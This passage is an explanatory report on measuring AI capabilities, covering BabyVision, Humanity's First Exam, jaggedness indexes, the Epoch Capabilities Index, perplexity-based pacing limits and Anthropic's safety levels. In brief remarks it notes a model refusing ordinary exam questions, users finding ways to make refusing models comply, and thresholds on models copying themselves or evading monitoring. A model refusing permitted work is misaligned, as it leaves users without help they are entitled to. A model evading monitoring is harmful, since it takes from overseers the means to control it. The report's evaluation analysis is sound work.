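On the short version, Gemini 3 Pro was the only model consistently above the average three-year-old, and it trailed six-year-olds by about 20 points. It therefore scored at most about 80%, and the average three-year-old scored lower than that. Chen and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that even three-year-olds solve effortlessly, but these scores show that can't be true of the whole short version.

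The comparison with children is rough. Each of the 20 questions is worth five points, so a 20-point gap is only four questions, and 20 questions cannot include all 22 types. Chen and colleagues also caution that children from other schools or cultures might score differently.

The models were uneven even within a single skill. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.3% on one type of line-following question and 13.2% on another. GPT-5.2 did worse than Gemini on the first type (55.6%) but better on the second (31.6%). Each type has only about 18 questions on average, so these scores are imprecise, but the gaps are large.

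Chen and colleagues blame what they call a verbalization bottleneck. In their account, models translate an image into something like language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever is hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. A person can follow a line through a crossing by eye, but a model that has turned the line into a list of directions may switch to the wrong line there.

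BabyVision concludes that progress will probably require new model designs, and offers some evidence. In one family of models from Alibaba, a version with 235 billion parameters scored 22.2%, compared with 14.6% for one with 4 billion, so size alone helped only slowly. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,400 similar puzzles, with rewards for correct answers, raised its score from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its visual tracking got slightly worse. Models that answered by drawing on the picture did no better at tracking, and none solved a single maze.

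### Scores with Python

Six months later, the scores were much higher. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company's announcement of a new model, gives BabyVision results for models that could write and run Python code while answering. Kimi K3 scored 85.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.2%, GPT-5.5 83.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Claude Fable 5 90.5%. (Some of Fable 5's answers may have come from Opus 4.8, which can take over when Fable 5 refuses a request.)

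These scores can't be compared directly with those from January, when the models couldn't use Python. With Python, a model can enlarge part of an image, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or compute a route through a maze. The rise from 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 81.2% for Opus 4.8 therefore reflects both a better model and access to Python, and how much each contributed is unknown.

Moonshot AI reports scores with and without Python for four other tests, which give some idea of how much it might contribute. Python added about 2 points to Kimi K3's score on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, and 6.5 points on CharXiv, which tests chart reading. It added 18 points on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles. If it also added 18 points on BabyVision, Kimi K3 would score about 68% without it, still well above January's best. But code may help more with BabyVision's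 mazes and tangled lines than with ZeroBench's puzzles, so the true figure could be lower.

The high scores are compatible with a verbalization bottleneck, since a model that can measure an image with code has less need to describe it in words. But they undermine the accompanying forecast, because developers found at least one way around the problem without waiting for models that reason in pictures.

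### What an age says about the pace of progress

A child who sees like a typical three-year-old will probably see like a typical six-year-old in about three years, so the comparison describes both the child's current ability and their likely pace of development. Describing a model as "below a three-year-old" gives only a rough level of ability, with no indication of whether the gap would take six months or ten years to close.

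The January rankings were not much help to a developer deciding how soon to test again either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored lowest of the six proprietary models in the main results, but in July an Anthropic model scored highest in Moonshot's comparison. Scores from several successive models, measured in the same way, would have been more useful.

The July scores also can't be matched to an age. The children answered only the 20 questions of the short version, without Python, so nobody knows what age would correspond to 85.7% on all 388 questions. The adult average is the only human score on the full test.

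### Right totals and wrong steps

One type of BabyVision question comes from a standard test of children's abilities. The child sees a stack of identical blocks and has to count them, including hidden ones that must be holding up the rest. Adults got all of these BabyVision questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 20.5% right.

In *Spatial-IQ*, Rim, Long and colleagues (2026) broke this task into nine simpler ones, in an order inspired by Piaget's work on how children learn to understand space. They asked, for example, how many columns and layers the stack in the same picture has, how many blocks are visible, and which blocks support the top one. People's answers showed the strong hierarchy that developmental psychology would predict. The best models often gave the right total but got some simpler questions wrong.

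This kind of dissociation makes failure on an easy task weak grounds for ruling out a harder ability. A tester who saw a model miscount the columns might wrongly conclude that it could not count the stack.

Rim and colleagues asked each question separately, so their results don't show how the models reached their totals. They also say the simpler steps are not proven prerequisites, and that some ways of counting may not need them. But training a model on the steps improved both its totals and its answers to the simpler questions, so the steps are useful to learn even if a model can often do without them.

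### How Humanity's First Exam selects its questions

Without tools, the models of late 2026 still often made visual errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Other questions use only text and involve tasks such as ordering a list or following a formatting instruction.

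The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants that need the same skill but change details such as names, clause order or picture layout. The correct answer may also change. A model that has mastered the skill should get all four right.

Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, chose the questions in several steps:

- They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain, and a failure had to look absurd for such a capable system.
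- They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. This left 315 families.
- Four people tried each original question, using nothing but pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. If fewer than three got it right, the researchers dropped the family, which left 251.
- An audit for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and unfaithful variants removed another 115 families.

The questions are therefore ones that some model failed and most people passed, so the results don't show how often models fail easy questions in general. Of the 18 models tested, 16 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the selection is less unfair to the tested models than it may seem.

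The selection also affects the human score. People scored 90.8% on the 136 original questions in the final exam. All four people answered 86 of these questions correctly, and three of the four answered each of the other 50 correctly, which gives (86 × 4 + 50 × 3) / 544 = 90.8%. On all 315 candidate questions, people scored 80.3%. Because the final questions were selected using these same answers, a new group of people would probably score somewhat below 90.8% on them.

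### The ceiling and the floor

Most tests report how often a model is right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated a ceiling, the chance that a model is right at least once in four tries, and a floor, the chance that it is right all four times. They based these estimates on six runs of each question.

If c of the six answers are correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

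ceiling = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

floor = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4).

Suppose a model is right five times out of six. Its score on a single try is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers, and five of them leave out the wrong one, so the floor is 5/15, or 33%. The ceiling is 100%, because any four answers include at least three correct ones. (Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but with so few tries that method overstates consistency on average.)

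| Correct answers out of 6 | Single try | Ceiling: at least one of four | Floor: all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |

The main measures apply to whole families. The family floor is the product of the four questions' floors, which gives the chance that all 16 answers are right. The family ceiling is the chance that at least one of the 16 is right. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family has a single-try score of 96% but a family floor of 33%. If it makes one mistake on each of the four questions, its single-try score is 83% and its family floor is about 1%.

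### How consistent the models were

The next table gives results for the five best models and two others, with each model at its highest tested level of reasoning.

| Model | Single try | Family ceiling | Family floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
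| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, and their family floors averaged 85.8%. Family floors differ widely between the best and worst models, while family ceilings barely differ because they require only one right answer in 16.

Kelly and colleagues infer from the high ceilings that the leading models rarely lack the ability to answer and mostly fail because they use it inconsistently. This is only partly convincing. Across the models, about half of the shortfall in the family floor came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9% of individual questions correctly at least once in four tries, and 97.5% correctly all four times. It was therefore almost perfectly consistent from one try to the next, and got about 2% of questions wrong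 every time. It could usually answer the other questions in the same family, but still lost points on the family floor.

Failing one question was only weak evidence that a model would fail a similar one. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any mistakes had them on just one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions together produced only 11 wrong answers. A tester who used only that one question would have concluded that most of these models lacked a skill they nearly always had.

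The human score of 90.8% is lower than the top models' single-try scores, so these models were more accurate than individual people on questions chosen for being easy for people. We can't tell from the exam whether the models are less consistent than people, because each person answered an original question once and never saw its variants, which leaves no human floor to compare with the models'. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of being right each time would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. The true figure could be much higher, because a person who can do a task can usually do it again. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon gives 49%, but its actual floor was 80.5%.

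### Errors of vision

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Many errors were near misses, such as a count off by one. A language model sorted the errors into these categories, and a second model from another developer assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. The 73% depends partly on the mix of questions, since 58% of them include an image.

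Longer reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon much more with text than with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues raised the model from low to high effort, its family floor rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. This fits the idea that reasoning in words can't recover what a model failed to see. The changes also mean that a floor depends on the effort setting as well as the model.

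Models were most accurate on mathematical and symbolic questions and least accurate on vision, while people showed the opposite pattern. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the kinds that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. In the final exam, the questions that all four people solved were no easier for models than those that only three solved.

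The way the questions were selected may explain some of this reversal, which looks like strong evidence against a shared order of difficulty. Every question had to be one that at least one model got wrong. By 2026, a symbolic question that a model failed, such as listing every capital letter in a sentence, was probably fiddly enough to trip up people too, while a model could fail a picture question that was obvious to a person. In LEVANTE-bench, which uses tasks psychologists designed to measure children, the order of difficulty for the more accurate models tended to be closer to the children's. The reversal in Humanity's First Exam is best taken as proof that many questions are easy for people but hard for models, not as an estimate of how human and model difficulty are related in general.

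### When one success is enough

The ceiling matters most when someone can try many times and recognise a success. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a working cyberattack, and each try is independent. An attacker who tries 50 times and runs each result has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once. A safety tester who tries six times has a 53% chance of seeing only failures. Testers need many tries to rule out an ability like this. They should also vary the wording, since a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra may fail one version of a question every time but correctly answer a nearly identical one.

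Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time in Humanity's First Exam, and Kelly and colleagues counted these refusals as failures, which lowered its family floor by 4.4 points. This scoring is reasonable in a test of whether people can depend on a model, but it would be a mistake in a test for dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses may still be able to do the task, and a user may find a way to make it comply.

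A model's worst performance matters when nobody is checking its work. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 97.8% of the time has only a 64% chance of completing 20 such tasks in a row without a mistake. A company that lets a model run its accounts or supervise other AI systems needs to know this figure more than the model's best performance.

Misuse can also depend on the floor. A user who can't tell the good steps in a long plan from the bad ones can't pick out the model's successes. An attacker can test a piece of code in seconds, but a novice may not learn that a laboratory procedure was wrong until weeks of work have failed. The ceiling then overstates what the novice could do with the model, though it remains the right guide for an expert who can spot the mistakes.

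## One capability score or an uneven profile

Ceilings and floors describe how reliably a model does one kind of task. Safety frameworks set a separate threshold for each danger, so developers also need to know how a model's abilities compare with one another. Some researchers draw a profile with one score for each ability. Others combine dozens of tests into a single number, because a model that scores higher than others on one test tends to score higher on most.

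### The jagged frontier

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023, after an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and better on most tasks. On one task that the researchers designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants using it were less likely to answer correctly than those without it. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, draw the lesson that how hard a task seems to people doesn't show whether AI can do it.

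Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a model smooth if it has the same strengths and weaknesses as a typical group of people.

### A jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose an index of how uneven a model is. For each task, they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how much people's scores vary:

z = (x − μ) / σ.

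A z of +2 means that the model is two human standard deviations above the average person. So that one extreme result doesn't swamp the rest, they clip each z at a limit C, such as 3, and count anything above 3 as 3 and anything below −3 as −3. The index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across N tasks:

J = √( (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ),

where z̄ is their average. An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task.

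They illustrate the method with two Gemini models and two tests. AIME is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong American high school students. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver has to work out the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
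| z in mathematics | | | +1.99 | +2.29 |
| z in visual reasoning | | | −1.02 | +0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 = 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved much more in visual reasoning than in mathematics, so its index is lower.

Part of this fall may come from the tests, because Gemini 3 Pro answered almost all the mathematics questions correctly and had little room to score higher. Full marks on both tests would give z scores of +2.50 and +1.57 and an index of 0.47, so even a model that made no mistakes would count as somewhat jagged. The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. Morris and colleagues treat the AIME entrants as experts, and a comparison with ordinary adults would put both models much further ahead in mathematics and raise the index.

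### Spikes that the index hides

Clipping hides how far a model exceeds people on its strongest tasks, which is the most important information for setting a capability threshold. Suppose a model scores 3 standard deviations above the human average on one task and 30 above it on another. With a limit of 3, both scores count as 3 and the index is zero, the value for a model with a perfectly even profile. Without clipping, the index would be 13.5. A score of 30 is impossible on a test like AIME, where full marks are only 2.5 standard deviations above the average, but it could happen on an open-ended measure such as the number of software flaws found in a day.

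Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to a level such as the 99.9th percentile of people, about 3.1 standard deviations above the average. That would make the limit easier to interpret, but the index would still treat a model just above that level as equal to one far above it.

The index also doesn't show whether a profile has a spike or a gap. A model with average human scores on nine tasks and +3 on the tenth has an index of 0.9, and so does a model that scores +3 on nine tasks and is average on the tenth. A safety team would worry about these two models for quite different reasons, but could tell them apart only from the full profile.

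A profile depends on which abilities researchers include. They could use psychologists' categories of mental ability, practical skills such as coding and persuasion, or the tasks people use AI for. The psychological categories are few enough to show on one chart, but Morris and colleagues warn that relying on them may lead testers to overlook AI skills that humans lack.

### A rising baseline as a warning

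Morris and colleagues argue that developers should track a model's general level across all abilities as well as its peaks. They call this level a "floor", a term Humanity's First Exam uses for consistency on repeated tries. They expect dangerous spikes to become more likely as the general level rises, since planning a biological attack or breaking into a computer network requires a combination of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. A more capable model with more even abilities may be better able to carry out the whole plan.

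This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The Gemini example covers two tasks and two models, and Morris and colleagues leave measuring real profiles to future research. A proper test would measure the baseline across a long series of models to see whether it rises before dangerous abilities appear and gives more warning than direct tests of those abilities. If both simply rise over time, a high baseline would accompany dangerous abilities without giving advance notice of them.

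They give reasons to expect a complicated relationship. A very uneven system may depend on people to fill its gaps and so be less likely to escape human control. Alternatively, it may pursue a narrow goal with great skill but too little common sense to foresee the consequences. They also allow that jaggedness may be temporary if a sufficiently advanced AI can teach itself whatever it lacks.

### A definition of AGI from human abilities

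*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a profile of ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading classification of human mental abilities.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
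| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

The total alone could mislead readers. GPT-5 scored 57 with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, but a model with 5.7 points in every ability would get the same total. The total more than doubled between the two models, while the standard deviation of the ten scores rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.1. The Gemini example showed the opposite trend, so whether models' abilities are becoming more even may depend on which abilities researchers include.

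Ten points mean a model has matched an educated adult, so skill beyond that adds nothing. This cap is reasonable for deciding whether an AI has the full range of human abilities, but it is much less useful for a safety framework, because a model could pass a dangerous threshold in biology or hacking with no change in its total. The zero for memory isn't very reassuring either, since an attacker can keep notes for the model.

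### Benchmarks that rise together

There is also strong evidence for a single capability score. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on a different kind of benchmark almost as well as its rank on a similar one.

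Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find what these scores have in common. The method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum alone accounted for about half of the variation. The large weights were all positive and similar in size (0.19 to 0.30), although the tests they applied to ranged from graduate-level science questions to repairing software.

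Human test scores show much the same pattern. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In modern data, a single component, called the general factor, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. By this measure, the general factor is about as strong in AI models as in people.

This is better evidence of a link between abilities than anything in the CoreCognition results, where many correlations were below 0.4. But even with a correlation of 0.73, about a quarter of the models in the bottom half on one benchmark would be in the top half on the other, if scores followed a normal distribution. Someone who used a poor result on the first benchmark to rule out ability on the second would often be wrong.

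### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, and fits an S-shaped curve to each that is close to the Rasch model of children's abilities. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D)),

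where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The fitting procedure looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

Suppose model X scores 90% on an old benchmark and 10% on a new one, while model Y has taken only the new one and scored 50%. If both benchmarks have the same slope, X's odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1 on the old test and 1 to 9 on the new one, so the odds are 81 times higher on the old test. Y's odds on the new test are even, so the index predicts odds of 81 to 1 on the old test, or a score of 98.8%. That prediction fails if Y is unusually weak in the skill the old test measures.

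Epoch AI's capability scores use an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In data to mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. Their confidence intervals, roughly 158 to 170 and 158 to 169, overlap almost completely.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, in which the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The assumptions behind the scale determine the size of the steps. The index is therefore better for ranking models than for measuring how much more capable one is than another.

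### What the general factor leaves out

The general component leaves about half of the variation between models unexplained. Epoch AI found only one further pattern in the remainder, and it was borderline by their statistical test. Models that score high on this smaller component are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The remaining components were no larger than expected from random data.

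The rest of the variation may still be important. A gap that affects one model on one benchmark would look like noise in this kind of analysis, because it appears in no other score. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they were.

The analysis can't show why one component dominates, because the two possible worlds Epoch AI describes would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for training in each area.

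The difference matters for safety frameworks because in the deep world, general progress would bring dangerous abilities with it, whether or not a developer trained for them. In the contingent world, a developer could leave out some dangerous skills, but heavy investment in one dangerous area could produce a sharp rise in ability there that ordinary benchmarks would miss. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since it fits Anthropic's emphasis on agentic coding. Epoch AI considers the industry's heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, but this is also inconclusive because specialised training may improve other skills too.

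### Correlation across models and evenness within one

High correlations between benchmarks don't show that any individual model is even. Four hypothetical models make this clear, with scores in human standard deviations:

| Model | Mathematics | Vision | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3 | 1.5 |
| B | +1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| C | +2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| D | +3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Models' scores in mathematics and vision could be perfectly correlated even if every model were three standard deviations better at mathematics. A correlation depends only on how the models compare with each other, so a weakness they all share does not affect it. The Epoch Capabilities Index treats a shared weakness similarly. If every model does badly at a visual task that children find easy, the fitting procedure assigns that benchmark a high difficulty, and one number per model can still fit the scores well.

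Scores on two tasks can also be uncorrelated across models when each model has an even profile. If several models all score close to the human average on both tasks, the small differences between them may be random.

The range of models in the sample also affects the correlation. Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that benchmarks covering many years will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Children's ages had the same effect in the study by Schidelko and colleagues. A developer comparing this month's leading models is looking at a narrow range, in which one ability predicts another less well than the overall correlation suggests.

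Both findings can therefore be true. Models get better at most things together, so developers have good reason to repeat all their dangerous-capability tests when general scores jump. But a tester still can't infer one ability from another in the same model.

### Putting people on the same scale

The single scale works less well when researchers add people to it. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, includes nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score close to chance on the science questions of GPQA, while many models do the reverse. A single score cannot represent this pattern, because the index's formula gives whoever has the higher capability a higher expected score on every benchmark. To fit everyone on one scale, the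 researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

They then gave each person or model four abilities instead of one, which predicted scores left out of the fitting much better. In late August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On agentic work they had roughly reached the level of a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles they had probably passed average people, but were still behind the experts. (The fourth ability came from older question-and-answer tests that nobody had run on recent models.)

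In science, an "expert level" score can mean little. On the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, the best model scored 87.5% and experts scored 60.5%. Every model since 2023 that the researchers placed on this scale ranked above all the human groups. They attribute this to the broad factual knowledge that such tests reward, and doubt that it is much evidence of an ability to do science.

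The four-ability version also has weaknesses. The researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, about six for each model or group of people, so they had to make assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of their ten runs put the human groups at different levels, and in those runs the best models were still worse than average people at abstract puzzles.

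Their formula also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. That may suit a benchmark with many separate questions, but not a long plan in which every step has to work. The researchers tried a version in which a test requires all its skills at once, but couldn't get it to converge on a solution.

Other evidence suggests that models become more humanlike as they improve, but slowly. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 cognitive science experiments, mostly about everyday reasoning, and measured how much of the variation in people's average answers each model's answers explained. Larger and newer models matched people more closely, but this match improved much more slowly than scores on mathematics and coding tests. The best model reached 59% on text experiments, compared with 93% when the researchers used half of the human participants to predict the other half.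 Many of the questions, such as who deserves more blame for an accident, have no correct answer, so a poor match isn't necessarily a lack of ability, but it does make a model's behaviour harder to predict from knowledge of people.

### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a single number of a different kind to set safety limits. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training rewards good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text before the reinforcement learning. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

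loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another has an average loss of (0.69 + 2.08) / 2 = 1.39. Its perplexity is 4, which is equivalent to choosing between four equally likely tokens each time.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers' varied techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single process, prediction. This view is close to Epoch AI's deep world. He wants companies to agree on limits, set by perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after the developers reach a milestone of their own, which is being able to understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

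He also published OpenAI's own record, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 and is measured on the company's private code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

The slow period is a problem for the proposal. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models released almost three years apart. Over part of that period, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 129 to 154. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining, so a limit on loss would have missed it.

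Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and praised the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

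| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of capability but sets no maximum. A developer therefore couldn't use a high loss to rule out a dangerous ability.

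Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Outside auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it hard to tell whether a subtler change in training was cheating.

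The limit could also have side effects. If companies can't improve pretraining, they may put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to cause unintended behavior in models. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then make a sudden leap when it ended. They still support the proposal, because even an incomplete limit would provide more time and companies could add to it later.

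Kaplan would combine loss with a general score for the finished model, such as the Epoch index, and with direct tests of whether the model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This suits uneven models better because a general score can prompt closer testing, while the direct tests check for particular dangers. The general score would still be hard to use as a strict limit. GPT-5.5 Pro has a confidence interval of about 158 to 170, so nobody could say with much confidence whether it was above or below a limit of 165.

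## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic has used both a single safety level for each model and a separate threshold for each danger. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It has since revised the policy eight times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December.

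### Levels modelled on laboratory safety

The idea of levels came from laboratory safety rather than human development. Anthropic (2023) described them as "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, which set the precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for pathogens such as the Ebola virus. Each level adds precautions to the one below, but an organism does not have to pass through the lower levels to be assigned to a higher one.

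Anthropic's first version defined three levels and left the rest for later:

| Level | Models | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a language model from 2018 or a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be useful | Basic security, rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs that the model could copy itself and survive without human help | Security against criminals and terrorists, long attempts by experts to obtain dangerous help |
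| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. According to a footnote in this version, "ASL-3" primarily meant a set of safeguards, but it could also describe a model whose abilities required them. The main text, however, defined the levels by describing models.

A model qualified for ASL-3 if it met either of the two conditions, which allowed for dangerous abilities emerging at different times. Skill alone did not raise a model's level, so a chess program could beat every human player and remain at ASL-1. The same safeguards applied whichever condition a model met. A model that qualified because it could copy itself would have needed the full set of protections against weapons misuse, even if it was weak in biology.

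Anthropic used a human comparison in its early guess about ASL-4, describing models at this level as more capable than the best humans in some key areas of concern, but not in every area.

Anthropic also pointed out a limit to the comparison with laboratories. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs covered systems nobody had built. Anthropic therefore defined only the next level up and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It also promised to pause training if its models became more capable before the matching safeguards were ready.

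### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to describe both models and safeguards. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), an ASL is only a group of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determine when a model needs them. Anthropic said it made the change to match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of "broad model categories".

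Deployment and security safeguards also became easier to apply separately. A deployment standard covers misuse by people with access to the model, and a security standard covers theft of the model. The weapons threshold required both at ASL-3. The AI research threshold required at least the ASL-3 security standard, but not the deployment standard, because the main concern was what the model could do for a developer who had it.

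A model's ability to copy itself and survive independently was no longer enough to trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic had originally included it because it wanted some threshold in place while it worked out the threats. The company later decided that the level of ability it had first considered did not justify ASL-3. Reaching that level would now prompt more testing and faster preparation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), from March of that year, divided each of the two remaining thresholds into an earlier and a later one:

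| Threshold | Ability, in brief | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) | Help people with basic technical training | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Help state weapons programmes | ASL-4 deployment and security expected |
| AI R&D-4 | Do an entry-level researcher's job | ASL-3 security and a written case about the risks of misaligned goals |
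| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, with a written case expected |

The capability threshold numbers did not share a common scale across domains. The level 4 threshold for weapons corresponded to ASL-4 safeguards, while the level 4 threshold for AI research corresponded to ASL-3 security. There was no AI R&D-3 threshold.

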